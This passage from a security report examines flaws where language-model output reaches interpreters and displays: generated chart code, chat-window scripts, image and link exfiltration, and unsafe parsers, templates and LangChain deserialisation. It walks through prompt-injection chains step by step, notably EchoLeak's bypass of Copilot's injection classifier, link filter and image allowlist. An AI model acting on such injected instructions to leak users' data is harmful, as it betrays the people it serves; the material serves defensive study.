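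The protection takes work to build, which helps explain why developers leave it out. Pigment (2026), a company that makes business-planning software, describes building a sandbox so that its agents could run generated Python. The sandbox had to accept code from an earlier step of an agent's work and give that code the right data. It also had to run both on developers' own machines and on Kubernetes, a system for managing containers across many servers, without slowing the product down much. The engineers started with a risk analysis, then built a prototype and later a production version that could handle large datasets.

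The need to pass data in and out is an obstacle to using a sandbox. When a program runs chart code with `exec` on its own server, the code can use the table already in memory. A sandbox blocks that access by design, so the program has to copy the table in and the finished chart out. The copying hardly matters for a few hundred rows, but for millions it may take longer than drawing the chart.

Large companies have the resources to sandbox generated code. OpenAI runs ChatGPT's data analysis in Docker containers under Kubernetes, and Trend Micro found that ChatGPT starts a container only when a conversation needs one, for example to run code or take in a file. If a free library made its sandbox compulsory, everyone who tried it would have to install Docker first and keep it running, and many would give up. That is probably why PandasAI's sandbox is optional, although this leaves the people who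 know least about the risk with the least protection.

Developers may also believe they have sandboxed generated code when they haven't. Trend Micro lists two main approaches to sandboxing, containers on the server and WebAssembly on the user's side. WebAssembly is a compact code format that browsers run in isolation from the rest of the computer. Flowise used Pyodide, a version of Python built on WebAssembly, which may have looked like a sandbox to its developers. But Flowise ran Pyodide on the server, outside any browser, and both the Airtable advisory and VulnCheck describe the result as unsandboxed. The protection a technology provides can depend heavily on where it runs, so developers need to test what the code can reach instead of relying on the component's name.

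### What a sandbox leaves exposed

Chart code has to read the data it plots, so a sandbox can't stop hostile code from reading whatever data the application copies into the sandbox. Flowise's Airtable Agent loads the table's contents into the Python environment before the model has written anything, although the first prompt needs only the column names. Isolating that environment would protect the server, but the generated code could still read the table.

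How much this matters depends on whose data it is. Suppose the sales assistant runs its chart code in a container that holds only the result of the manager's query, with no database password or network connection. A manager who attacks the assistant directly then gains access only to a table they asked for and will see anyway. The risk is greater if the application copies the whole sales database into the container to save time, or reuses one container for several managers. If the container has a network connection, an indirect injection could send the manager's figures to someone outside the company. Most of the remaining risk therefore comes from what developers put in the container and what they leave connected, and these decisions are much easier to get right than a filter.

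Sandboxed code can also cause harm outside the sandbox. Docker, which offers sandboxes for programming agents, warns that an agent can still affect its user through shared resources and permitted network channels. If the agent works directly in a shared project folder, it can change files that other tools will later run automatically outside the sandbox. A charting feature shares less, but the application still has to treat the chart it returns as untrusted. Hostile code can also draw an incorrect chart, for example by swapping the bars for two regions. A sandbox would not detect the error, and a manager might well act on it.

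### Charts without generated code

For an ordinary chart, the model needs to supply only the chart type, the column for each axis, and perhaps a title. The application can supply the code itself. MITRE recommends this kind of redesign first for code injection.

Software that makes charts from users' requests is older than current language models. *VisPath* (2025) describes early systems such as Voyager and Eviza, which used hand-written rules to match a request to a predefined chart template. VisPath instead tries to improve the chart code that models write. Part of its aim is to get more of that code to run, so generated chart code evidently has reliability problems even when nobody is attacking it.

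The simplest replacement is a fixed set of functions. RactoGateway, a library that includes a tool for analysing databases, offers ten chart types, including bars, lines, heatmaps and funnels. The user picks one, or the library infers a suitable type from the kinds of data in the columns, without calling a model. Snowflake's *Data visualization in Cortex Code Desktop* describes an agent that draws each chart through one internal capability, `visualize_data`. Vanna 2.0 seems to have adopted this approach too. In Vanna AI's *Custom Charts*, the model calls a charting tool with a file name, a chart type, two columns and a title. Vanna labels that page as placeholder text written by a language model and possibly inaccurate, so it is weak evidence of what the code does.

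A declarative chart description gives the model more freedom. The model specifies what the chart should contain, and a separate program draws it. In Vega-Lite, a widely used format, a description might specify bars as the mark, the region for one axis and the sales figure for the other. The description cannot instruct the drawing program to open a file or contact another machine unless the program offers that as a feature. A successful injection could still produce a misleading chart, but it would no longer give the attacker control of the server.

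The application still has to check the values the model fills in. A file name, for example, could refer to a file that the user isn't allowed to see. These checks are feasible, unlike checking Python code, because each field has a narrow range of acceptable values, such as a fixed list of chart types.

Developers lose flexibility with a fixed list of charts. The list won't include the unusual chart that somebody needs once a year, and it may not allow an odd combination of annotations and axes. How much this matters depends on the product. In Vanna, charts were a convenience beside the SQL, and Vanna already had standard charts to fall back on, so most users would have lost little if it had given up generated code. PlotAI would have lost some of its appeal. PandasAI can't switch to a fixed list without becoming a different product, because its users may ask for any analysis that Python can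 express, so a sandbox is the realistic choice. At least among these cases, the auxiliary features were easier to make safe.

Replacing generated code with a chart description also moves the sink, the point where untrusted output can do harm, usually to the browser. A drawing library interprets it there, and the description's titles and labels may contain text that the browser treats as markup.

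## Displaying answers: images, web content and diagrams

Most models write in Markdown, a notation that uses a few symbols to mark headings, tables, links and images. To display an answer, the interface converts the Markdown into HTML, the language of web pages, and the browser draws the page. Some interfaces also let raw HTML through or convert other notations into diagrams. The display is a sink because parts of the answer act as instructions to the browser.

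Those instructions can do harm in two ways. Active content runs as code in the reader's browser or desktop program. It includes scripts, HTML that contains scripts, and some diagram and vector-image formats. An ordinary image runs no code, but the browser has to request it from a server, and the address can carry data out. A link preview, the title and thumbnail that a messaging app shows under a link, poses the same risk.

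Most of these attacks work without a click. Active content typically runs once the page displays it, images load automatically, and messaging apps fetch previews when a message arrives. Only an ordinary link requires the reader to click. In the sales assistant, a customer could attempt any of these attacks through the notes field on the order form.

### Scripts in the chat window

ChuanhuChatGPT is an open-source web interface for chatting with language models. It displays messages with a component from Gradio, a Python library for building such interfaces. According to Gradio's *Chatbot* documentation, which advises against switching sanitising off, the component sanitises messages by default. Ma and colleagues report that ChuanhuChatGPT had it switched off. The developers may have wanted to show their own formatting that the sanitiser would have removed.

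NVD's *CVE-2024-3402* (2024) notes that the application made some effort to validate what users typed, but did not adequately check what the model wrote. In effect, the developers trusted the model's output. Checking the user's question offers little protection here, because the model can write dangerous markup that does not appear in the question.

OSV's *CVE-2024-3402* (2024) describes a flaw that let an attacker's script run in other users' browsers. The entry lists a severity score of only 6.8, partly because the attacker needs an account and a victim has to do something first. The score also counts no harm to integrity, which is a little lenient for a flaw that could let someone hijack another user's browser.

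The developers fixed the flaw by restoring sanitisation in the component that displays every message. Ma and colleagues compared this fix with an automated repair agent's patch, which neutralised HTML in the code that converts ordinary messages. The patch stopped three variants of the attack, but messages that the program had already wrapped in HTML skipped the neutralising step, so the same attack still worked through them. Automated repair generally does badly on display flaws. This example suggests that it does so because a program can have several code paths that display content, and a patch to one of them can look complete.

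Embrace The Red's *DeepSeek AI* describes a similar flaw in DeepSeek's chat website, found almost by accident. The researcher asked the model to list some well-known test strings for cross-site scripting, and the page ran one of them instead of showing it as text. No attacker was involved at that point.

The researcher then showed that an uploaded document could cause the same thing through indirect prompt injection. The script could read the token that kept the user logged in, and anyone with that token could take over the account. DeepSeek had no obvious channel for security reports, so the researcher used the app's contact form. The company fixed the flaw a day after it and the researcher exchanged a few messages.

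Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian classify the DeepSeek case as reflected cross-site scripting, because the page displayed the model's reply immediately to the person in the conversation. The ChuanhuChatGPT flaw is stored cross-site scripting, in which the application saves the text and displays it later. The saved text might be a support ticket, a shared report or an old conversation in a log viewer, and the person who opens it may have more privileges than the person who chatted with the model.

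### Diagrams and desktop programs

A browser normally confines a script to the website it came from, but a desktop chat program may not. Many of these programs use Electron, a framework for building desktop programs out of web pages, and developers can give those pages access to the operating system. If they give too much access, a flaw in how the program displays text can allow remote code execution.

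Several such flaws have involved Mermaid, a popular notation for diagrams. The model writes a short description of boxes and arrows, with labels that can contain HTML, and the Mermaid library draws it. Lobe Chat, an open-source chat application, passed descriptions from both users and the model to the library without sanitising them. According to OSV's *GHSA-4gpc-rhpj-9443* (2026), an attacker could inject a script this way and use it to gain code execution, and the flaw has a severity score of 9.6.

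DeepChat, another open-source chat program, had much the same problem. Its developers first tried to fix it with a filter that used text patterns to strip dangerous attributes from the diagram. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66481* (2025) reports that attackers could get around the filter by writing the same HTML differently, and that no fix existed when the record was published on 9 December.

A second record, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-67744* (2025), followed a week later and explains the flaw better. Unsafe Mermaid settings let a script run, and the program let anything on the page use its channel to the operating system. The pattern filter addressed neither cause. Closing the channel alone would have kept a hostile diagram from running commands on the computer, but its script might still have read the conversation. Version 0.5.3 contains a patch.

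AnythingLLM Desktop, which answers questions about a user's documents, uses one component to display a reply as it arrives and another to display it in the conversation history. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-32626*, only the history component sanitised messages correctly. The program also inserted an image's text description into the page without escaping it. Because Electron was configured insecurely, a script injected this way could run code on the user's computer.

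The attack worked with default settings and required only normal chatting from the user. Wiz's *CVE-2026-32626* gives the score as 9.6 and credits Jingcheng Yang, Zhengyu Liu and Jianjun Chen, who disclosed the flaw in March 2026. A tester who checked only saved conversations would probably have concluded the display was safe.

### Images, links and previews that carry data out

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that when a browser requests a web address, it sends the website the address itself, which websites commonly log. An attacker can therefore use a prompt injection to instruct the model to write an address on the attacker's server that includes private data from the conversation. If the address is for an image, the browser requests it immediately and the data appears in the attacker's log, while the reader might notice a broken image or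 nothing at all.

Sandboxing generated code doesn't help with this, because no generated code runs and the request comes from the reader's own browser. NVIDIA credits the security researcher Johann Rehberger with publishing the vulnerability in mid-2023. Its red team still finds it in applications, and lists it among its three most significant findings, along with running generated code and poor permissions on the documents a model can search.

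With an ordinary link, the attacker has to persuade someone to click. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. A phishing email got Copilot to search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a link, using invisible characters. Microsoft learned of the flaw in February 2024 and fixed it that July.

Even a link meant to help the user can disclose information about them. OpenAI's *ChatGPT generated links* gives the example of a user who asks where to buy a car nearby and gets a link with "London" in its address. By following the link, the user tells the car site where they live. Leaking links are hard to filter out because they may differ from useful ones only in what information they contain and whether the user would mind sharing it.

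Messaging platforms such as Slack and Discord fetch any address in a message to show a link preview with a title and picture, so a chatbot that posts an address can leak data before anyone reads the message or clicks the link. Willison (2024), in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, passes on Rehberger's advice that an app posting to Slack can turn off preview fetching. The chatbot's developer can easily overlook this setting, having not built the preview feature, and may never have thought of it as part of the product. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* found that OpenClaw, an agent that people talk to through messaging apps, was exposed by default on Telegram.

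### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

EchoLeak, also known as CVE-2025-32711, is the best-documented leak through an image request. Copilot answers an employee's questions by retrieving emails, files and chats that seem relevant and adding them to the prompt. An email from a stranger can therefore end up beside confidential documents. Researchers at Aim Labs, then part of the company Aim Security, showed that one email could make Copilot send some of that material out. Microsoft had several safeguards in place, and Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains how each of them failed:

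1. A classifier looked for prompt injections before they could reach the model. The researchers worded their email as instructions to its human recipient, and the classifier let it through.
2. Copilot removed outside links from its answers. The filter recognised the usual Markdown notation for a link but missed a less common one, so a link with private data in its address survived. The employee would still have had to click it.
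3. The filter had the same gap for images, which need no click. The browser refused to load the image, however, because Microsoft had given it a list of permitted image sources and the researchers' server was not on it.
4. A Microsoft Teams service was on the list, and it would fetch other addresses on request. The browser contacted Teams, Teams contacted the researchers' server, and the data left in the address.

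Before the Teams service, the researchers found a similar route through SharePoint, Microsoft's service for hosting company sites, but it required the employee to accept an invitation to an unfamiliar site. They could also make Copilot omit the email from the references under its answer, so the employee would have had little reason to suspect the email.

"Zero-click" here means that the employee did not have to open the email or follow a link. The employee still had to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email, but this requirement is easily met in a company that uses Copilot every day.

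Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025. According to the timeline in *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May and published an advisory on 11 June. Customers did not need to install anything, and Microsoft saw no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack.

Ravia presents EchoLeak as the first practical attack of its kind. Willison (2025) calls it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products, and seems right about the mechanism. EchoLeak was new mainly because it needed so little from the victim, in a product with so many defences. Reddy and Gujral say that earlier attacks were largely considered theoretical because nobody had confirmed a real breach, but nobody has confirmed one with EchoLeak either.

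INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) gives the flaw a score of 9.3 and classifies it as CWE-77, command injection, although the attack did not run a command in the usual sense. A search for display flaws under CWE-79, cross-site scripting, would therefore miss this one, even though it is the most prominent.

### SearchLeak, a year later

In 2026 the security company Varonis reported another attack chain in Copilot, which it named SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824). When a user clicked a link to Copilot's enterprise search page, Copilot treated text in the link's address as a prompt. Copilot's answer then included an image, and the browser's request for that image carried the data away. The attack needed no further clicks. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and then fixed it.

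Copilot had a safeguard that should have turned the image into harmless text, but it ran too late. According to The Next Web, Copilot wrapped its output in code blocks, which browsers display as plain text, only after it had finished generating the answer. The browser was already rendering the answer as it arrived, so it sent the request before Copilot added the code blocks. AnythingLLM's flaw also involved text that was still arriving. Showing an answer as the model writes it is convenient, but it means the reader's browser briefly handles text before later checks have run.

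The final step relied on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which was on the list of permitted image sources and whose image search would pass a request on to another server. Ravia had already published that list, including Bing's addresses, in 2025. Microsoft had since closed the route through Teams, but the general weakness remained, because a trusted service would still fetch addresses for anyone.

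### Cleaning text at the last step

The surest defence against active content is escaping, the output encoding that MITRE recommends against cross-site scripting. It is simple, but it removes bold type, tables and links. Most chat products therefore sanitise instead, keeping permitted formatting and removing the rest. This is harder because the sanitiser has to parse the text the same way the browser does. DeepChat's pattern filter failed because it did not parse the text that way.

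Sanitising works best as the last step before display, in one place that every message passes through. Earlier checks, such as the repair agent's patch for ChuanhuChatGPT, miss messages that take another route. They can also miss markup that a later step creates, for instance when a diagram library turns a label into HTML. If an answer appears gradually, the application has to sanitise each update before drawing it or hold the answer back until it is complete. Holding it back is safer but makes the product feel slower.

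A desktop program should also deny its pages direct access to the operating system, to limit what a script can do if it gets past the sanitiser. Products that let a model build small web applications cannot just remove the scripts, because the user wants them. OpenAI runs such applications in a sandbox that detects unexpected communications and asks the user to consent to them.

None of this reliably stops an image from leaking data. A sanitiser that removes scripts will usually leave an ordinary image in place, because most images are harmless and there is nothing wrong with the markup.

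### Restricting where images come from

A content security policy is a set of rules that a website sends with a page to tell the browser where it may load images, scripts and other material from. NVIDIA recommends a policy that limits images to a fixed list of safe sites. The browser enforces the policy whatever the model writes, so the defence does not depend on recognising a prompt injection. The EchoLeak attack bypassed the classifier and the link filter first, and it bypassed the policy only because the list of allowed sites included one that the attack could use.

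The version of that list that Ravia published has more than two dozen distinct entries, several of which cover every address under a domain. One entry permits all SharePoint sites, including any that an attacker sets up. A large company will find it hard to keep such a list short, because many of its own products supply images to the page. It would at least have to exclude services that fetch content from other addresses or host material from strangers, and recheck each listed service whenever it gained a feature.

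Restricting images is easier in a small application. The sales assistant draws its own charts and needs no pictures from elsewhere, so its policy could permit images only from its own server. That would stop a customer's note from sending the manager's figures out through an image, provided the server itself doesn't fetch outside addresses.

An image rule does not affect links that a reader clicks or link previews that a messaging service fetches from its own servers. The developer has to turn previews off in the message, where the service allows this, or keep untrusted addresses out of the message.

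### Showing addresses and fetching only public ones

For links, NVIDIA suggests showing the reader the full address before connecting to an outside site, or making links inactive so that the reader must copy and paste them. Both give an attentive reader a chance to notice a suspicious address. But many legitimate addresses are long and full of meaningless characters, and an attacker can encode stolen data to look the same. The exploit of the 2024 Copilot flaw hid data in invisible characters, so an interface would also have to make those visible.

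OpenAI's account of link safety starts with two weaknesses of trusted-site lists. Many reputable sites redirect visitors, so a link to a trusted site can lead to an attacker's site. Strict lists also produce frequent warnings, and people who see many false alarms learn to click through them.

The company instead checks the exact address. A crawler, a program that reads public web pages much as a search engine does, builds an index of addresses without access to anyone's conversations. Before ChatGPT fetches an address automatically, the system looks for it in this index. If the address is there, it existed independently of the user's conversation and is much less likely to contain the user's secrets. If it isn't, the system directs the agent to try another site or warns the user that the link may share information from the conversation.

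This rule suits the problem because EchoLeak depended on a newly composed address containing private data. Although that address began on a Microsoft domain, it would presumably not have been in the index, so the check would have refused it even if nobody knew that the Teams service could forward requests.

The rule has drawbacks, though. A page that is new or behind a login may be safe but missing from the index. Some website owners ask OpenAI not to index their sites, so ChatGPT asks users to confirm every link to them. Few developers of small chat applications could build their own web index. OpenAI also claims only that the check protects against data leaking through the address itself. The check does not guarantee that a page is truthful or free of harmful instructions for the model.

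A warning's effectiveness also depends on how the user responds to it. OpenAI's system, Safe Url, can show the user what information a request would send and ask for confirmation, or block the request. Showing the information is more useful than showing only the URL, because a user can more easily decide whether to share their email address with a site than read a string of encoded characters.

### What readers lose without rich content

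NVIDIA lists disabling active content entirely as a last resort. Amazon took a similar step with Amazon Q for Business, its assistant for companies, after a flaw let data leak through links. According to *Trust No AI*, Amazon fixed this by no longer rendering links. Readers could then no longer click through from an answer to a source.

The loss from removing links, images or diagrams depends on what the product is for. An assistant that answers from company documents is much more useful with links to them, because readers can more easily check the answers and catch the model's mistakes. Images from outside sites matter less in most office tools, but they matter a good deal to someone comparing products or looking up a plant. Without diagrams, readers have to follow a process in prose, which may be manageable with three steps but not with thirty.

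Restricting what the model reads also limits what it can answer. Reddy and Gujral mention that Microsoft's patches reportedly added options to keep Copilot from using outside communications in some contexts. This restores the separation between outsiders' text and internal documents, but Copilot may then miss a supplier's email that answers the user's question. NVIDIA suggests letting users exclude external email or search it as a separate source, so that people who want a summary of the day's messages can still get one.

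In many products, developers could block automatic requests to outside servers and still keep most of the formatting, since bold type, tables and code samples don't need them. An interface can show a grey box in place of an outside image and load the image only when the reader clicks, as some email programs have long done. Readers then have to click for each image, and some will do so without thinking, but the data is not sent until they do.

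## Parsers, templates, logs and event streams

Other helpers handle the model's text before and after it reaches the browser. A parser extracts values from it, a template engine merges text into a standard layout, and a logger stores the exchange for later review. None of these tasks requires running the text, but in several published flaws, a helper interpreted some of it as code or as an object to rebuild.

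*Don't say "Jehova" to an LLM* (2025), by Austria's computer emergency response team, CERT.at, describes this confusion of data with code as a never-ending problem that has taken a new form with language models. It compares the problem to confusing quoting a sentence with saying it, and gives the example of an actor who slipped a marriage vow into a colleague's script. People can argue about whether the colleague made a promise by reading the vow out on set, but a program needs a fixed rule for marking text as quoted, and every component that handles the text has to follow it.

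### Tool arguments in vLLM

A tool-call parser in vLLM has to convert each argument the model writes into the type the tool expects, so that the characters "12" become a number. The tool's description normally specifies these types. When the parser for Qwen3-Coder, a programming model from Alibaba, did not recognise a type, it passed the text to Python's `eval`. `eval` turns "[1, 2]" into a list, but it also runs any function call in the text.

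The project's advisory on the flaw (CVE-2025-9141), which OSV reproduces, lists three conditions: the two settings that automatic tool calling always requires had to be on, and a parameter's type had to be missing or unrecognised. Anyone running Qwen3-Coder for an agent would probably have those settings on. The third condition depended on whoever wrote the tool's description, who had little reason to see a missing type as a security problem.

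The flaw affected vLLM versions 0.10.0 and 0.10.1, and version 0.10.1.1 fixes it. GitLab's *CVE-2025-9141* (2025) is dated 21 August. The flaw has a severity score of 8.8. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-9141* rates it important rather than critical because the attacker needs an account on the server. That rating makes sense if people log in to the vLLM server themselves, but an agent may well log in on its users' behalf. If the agent also reads web pages, a stranger without an account could influence the arguments through text on those pages.

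The parser only needed to read plain values, which Python's `ast.literal_eval` already does. That function accepts values such as numbers, strings and lists, and rejects function calls. A parser can also be a security risk without running any code. GitLab's *CVE-2025-48887* (2025) describes another vLLM tool-call parser, which used a complex, nested regular expression to recognise calls. An attacker could make the matching so slow that the server became unavailable.

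Parsing flaws may be fairly easy to repair. Ma and colleagues tested 20 combinations of repair agent and model on the flaws in their dataset. Three combinations repaired every parsing flaw, whereas most combinations repaired none of the display flaws. They suggest that parsers have more explicit interfaces, which make the correct behaviour easier to infer. But the dataset contains only three parsing flaws, so the result is weak evidence for a general rule.

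### A calculation field in Langroid

Langroid is a Python framework for building applications on language models. One of its agents, `LanceDocChatAgent`, answers questions about a collection of documents. The model fills in a query plan, whose `dataframe_calc` field can hold a calculation to run on a table. Langroid passed the contents of this field to pandas's `eval` function. NVD's *CVE-2025-46725* warns that an attacker might use this to run malicious commands and take over the host machine.

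OSV's *CVE-2025-46725* (2025) dates the record to 20 May and lists a score of 8.1. On the same day, GitLab's *CVE-2025-46724* (2025) reported that another Langroid agent, which answers questions about tables, also used the pandas function. Both agents are auxiliary if the product being assessed is Langroid, since developers can build many other things with the framework.

Langroid's developers intended to evaluate an expression from the model, so the flaw has as much in common with generated chart code as with vLLM's parser. This could be easy to miss because the query plan has named fields, which make it look like data. Such a plan is safer than generated code only if none of its fields accepts code.

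Version 0.53.15 sanitises the input by default and adds warnings to the documentation. Filters on generated Python worked poorly in PandasAI and Flowise. This one may work better, because calculations on table columns need far less of Python than arbitrary analysis does.

### Templates as programs

A template is a text with gaps, such as a letter that begins "Dear" and leaves room for a name. A template engine renders the template by filling the gaps. Jinja2, a widely used engine for Python, also lets a template contain conditions and loops, look up attributes of the objects it receives and call functions. A Jinja2 template is therefore a small program, and an attacker who writes one may be able to use the supplied objects to reach the rest of Python.

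An outsider's text can enter this process either as a value for one of the gaps or as the template itself. The engine inserts a value as text, so if a customer's name looks like template code, that code appears in the letter as written. But if the application uses the customer's text as the template, the engine carries out any instructions in it.

LangChain makes the same distinction in its advisory on another flaw, CVE-2025-65106. According to the copy at CIRCL, the danger was from attackers who controlled the template string, "not just template variables". The vulnerable templates used Python's own, much simpler f-string notation, but an attacker could still use them to read the internal properties of objects. LangChain also tightened its handling of Jinja2 templates as a precaution.

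Users sometimes have a good reason to write templates. Jinja's *Sandbox* gives the example of an internal reporting system in which staff design their own emails. For such cases, Jinja offers a restricted environment that can intercept and forbid access to attributes and method calls. According to the documentation, the sandbox alone is not perfect security. A short template can still produce a very large output, so the application should limit memory and processing time. It should also give the template only the data it needs. Because Jinja doesn't parse JavaScript, the finished text may still need cleaning before a browser displays it.

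### Who writes the template

spacy-llm connects language models to spaCy, a library for analysing text. CIRCL's *ghsa-793v-gxfp-9q9h* (2025) reproduces a GitHub advisory from 5 March, according to which attackers could run arbitrary code in version 0.7.2 by injecting a payload into "the template field". Version 0.7.3 fixed the flaw.

The advisory doesn't mention who fills in the `template` field, but the documentation makes it fairly clear that the model doesn't. spaCy's *Large Language Models* describes spacy-llm, a package that sends prompts to a model and turns the replies into structured results. The settings for its summarisation task define `template` as a custom prompt template to send to the model, with a Jinja file as the default. Prodigy is a labelling tool by the same makers, and its *Large Language Models (LLMs)* explains that a task combines a prompt generator, which is where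 the template belongs, with a response parser. spacy-llm renders the template before the model receives anything, so an attacker would need some way to supply it, perhaps through an application that lets users write their own.

Shifat and colleagues interpret this advisory differently, as an example of how a weakness label can miss a model's part in an attack. They describe the attack as working through template-based prompts and "model-generated content". The advisory supports the part about templates but doesn't mention generated content. Under the strict test, a flaw counts as an LLM-in-the-loop vulnerability only if it would not exist without the model. The flaw in spacy-llm would still exist, so it doesn't qualify.

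Two similar cases don't qualify either:

- llama-cpp-python, a library for running models on one's own computer, took a chat template from the downloaded model file and rendered it without a sandbox, according to OSV's *GHSA-56xg-wfcc-g829*. The template came with the model, but it was part of the file rather than something the model wrote.
- PySpur, a tool for building AI workflows, had a Jinja2 flaw that attackers could reach through an argument called `user_message`. OSV's *CVE-2025-6518* (2025) lists versions up to 0.1.18 as affected.

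Model output would become a template if, for example, the sales assistant had the model design a reusable report layout and then rendered it with Jinja2. The developer would have to choose that design and could notice the risk. LangChain had a less visible route from a model's reply to a template, which began with how the framework stored its records.

### LangChain's reserved marker

A LangChain application handles messages, tool calls and other objects that it may need to store or send elsewhere. The functions `dumps` and `dumpd` write these objects out as dictionaries, which are collections of named fields, and `load` and `loads` rebuild them. Cyata (2025), a security company, published an account of how its researcher found a serious flaw in this process, which became CVE-2025-68664. The flaw worked as follows:

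1. On writing, LangChain added a field named `lc` to a dictionary to mark it as one of the framework's own objects.
2. Some objects also contained free-form dictionaries, such as the extra details attached to a model's response. LangChain wrote these out unchanged, even if they already had a field named `lc`.
3. On reading, LangChain took every dictionary with the marker to be an object and rebuilt whatever it described. It could not tell its own markers from those that had arrived in the data.

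Step 2 needed an escape, a wrapper that makes the reading code treat its contents as plain data. In text formats, a backslash before a quotation mark that belongs to the text serves the same purpose.

Once a prompt injection had put the marker into a model's response, the application completed the attack by itself, without the user or developer having to load a suspicious file. It might write the response to an event stream, which reports on a run in progress, and read it back a moment later.

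The advisory, in the copy at OSV, lists 12 affected flows:

| What the application is doing | Affected flows |
|---|---|
| Reporting on a run as it happens | `astream_events` (version 1), `astream_log` |
| Keeping or reviewing past conversations and runs | `RunnableWithMessageHistory`, `LangSmithRunChatLoader`, `StringRunEvaluatorChain` |
| Storing documents or reusing earlier answers | `InMemoryVectorStore.load`, `create_lc_store` and `create_kv_docstore`, `MultiVectorRetriever`, the caches in `langchain-community` |
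| Fetching shared components | `hub.pull` |
| Calling the functions directly | `dumps` or `dumpd` followed by `load` or `loads`; `load` or `loads` on untrusted data |

Many of these are conveniences that record what a model has done or keep it from repeating work. A developer who called none of the four functions directly could still depend on them through a chat history or a cache. Version 2 of `astream_events` was not vulnerable, so one application could be exposed while another with nearly identical code was not. Cyata advised developers to upgrade rather than rely on a quick review to find every affected path.

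### Leaked secrets and conditional code execution

The advisory demonstrates how an attacker could steal secrets. Applications often keep passwords and service keys in environment variables, which are settings that the operating system passes to a program. LangChain's format had a special entry for secrets that named an environment variable. When the code reading the data found such an entry, it replaced the entry with the variable's value. This lookup was on by default, so an attacker who got such an entry into the data could make the application insert a real key.

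The attacker then had to get the key out. If the application returned the rebuilt data, for instance in a chat history that the model could see, the attacker might read it there. Cyata also found a method that worked without seeing the application's replies. LangChain would rebuild only classes (types of object) from a list of trusted packages, and most of these did nothing harmful when created. But at least one immediately sent a web request, and an attacker could choose both its destination and the secret it carried.

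The permitted classes included `PromptTemplate`, which can hold a Jinja2 template, so an attacker could make the application rebuild a template they chose. Code would run only if another part of the application then rendered that template. Cyata found no way to trigger the rendering through `loads` alone. It suspected that a direct route to code execution existed but had not confirmed one.

OSV's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025) gives the flaw a score of 9.3 (critical) and classifies it as unsafe deserialisation. Its vector string lists high harm to confidentiality, low harm to integrity and none to availability. That fits stolen secrets much better than remote code execution, which the score and classification alone might suggest. The score is still so high partly because an attacker needs no account and no action from a user.

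### Why nobody noticed the missing escape

The flaw lasted about two and a half years in one of the most widely used AI frameworks. Cyata's researcher thinks auditors missed it because they examined `load`, where the damage occurs, while the mistake was in `dumps`. The mistake was also missing code, which is harder to spot than a faulty line.

This explanation is persuasive. Even before the fix, LangChain's reading code checked each class against a list of trusted packages, so its developers had evidently considered hostile input there. That check might well have satisfied an auditor. People also had reason to trust the data because it appeared to come from the application's own writing code. The researcher, too, started with the reading code, looking for places where untrusted data could do harm, and got to the writing code only by asking how an attacker could reach those places.

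Other causes probably contributed. Cyata found plenty of earlier research on LangChain's tools and integrations but very little on the core library. Low bounties may also have discouraged researchers from spending weeks reading serialisation code. LangChain paid $4,000 for this report through Huntr, but its previous awards had not exceeded $125.

LangChain's JavaScript version had a closely related flaw, so companies using both versions had to patch both. Docker's *CVE-2025-68665* describes the same unescaped `lc` field in the method that writes objects out. Because the two versions share a design, this is weak evidence that different developers tend to make the same mistake.

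### LangChain's fixes

The researcher reported the flaw on 4 December 2025, and LangChain published its advisory less than three weeks later. Versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 add the missing escape. They also change three defaults in the reading code:

- It rebuilds only classes on a narrower list, unless the developer permits others.
- It no longer fills in secrets from environment variables.
- It refuses to rebuild Jinja2 templates.

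The escape corrects the mistake, and the new defaults limit the damage if a marked dictionary still gets through. LangChain accepted that the defaults would break some existing applications, though most developers would not have to change their code.

The extra protection proved useful. In May 2026 LangChain published a second advisory for CVE-2026-44843, which has a score of 8.2. According to OSV, a weakness in the check for marked secrets let some hostile dictionaries bypass the new escape. Three of the 12 flows (`astream_log`, version 1 of `astream_events` and `RunnableWithMessageHistory`) could also still rebuild any class on LangChain's full trusted list, more than they needed. Versions 0.3.85 and 1.3.3 contain the fixes.

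One likely consequence of the second flaw was a falsified chat history. An attacker could make the application rebuild a message that appeared to come from the user, the assistant or the developer's standing instructions, and `RunnableWithMessageHistory` would store it with the real messages. If the application later included the history in the model's input, the false message could influence every reply that followed.

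Applications that converted each request to a plain string before passing it to LangChain were unlikely to be exposed, because a string cannot contain a dictionary that LangChain would rebuild. LangChain now advises developers to use `load` and `loads` only on data from trusted storage, and never to parse requests or chat messages in general. Future versions will require developers to specify which objects the functions may rebuild.

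### Misleading messages in Auto-GPT's console

A log can also cause harm when someone only views it. Auto-GPT, an experimental agent from 2023, displayed its activity in a terminal and coloured messages by type. Some of these messages were meant to help the user decide which commands the agent should run.

Terminals interpret certain character sequences as instructions to change a colour or move the cursor. NVD's *CVE-2023-37275* explains that in Auto-GPT before version 0.4.3, a malicious website could get the model to repeat such sequences in encoded form, causing the console to display misleading messages. MITRE's *System logs spoofable in Auto-GPT via ANSI control sequences* (2023) rates the flaw's severity as low, at 3.1, with some harm to integrity and none to confidentiality or availability.

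That score is fair for false text on a screen, but it doesn't account for users relying on the text to decide whether to approve a command. Requiring approval for each command is a safeguard only if users can trust what the screen shows. A convincing false message might have persuaded someone to approve a command they would otherwise have refused, and that command could have done much more harm than the score reflects.

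### Blocked answers in OpenAI's log viewer

Developers who build applications on OpenAI's models can review past conversations on the company's website. The log viewer rendered answers as Markdown, including images, so opening a log could send data out through an image request. PromptArmor's *OpenAI API Logs* demonstrates this with a mock tool that checks bank customers' identities. The tool combined a customer's private details with content from several web sources, one of which contained a prompt injection.

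The injection made the model write an image address containing the customer's details. A second model flagged the answer, and the tool never displayed it. But when a developer opened the flagged conversation in the log viewer to investigate, their browser requested the image, which sent the details to the attacker's server.

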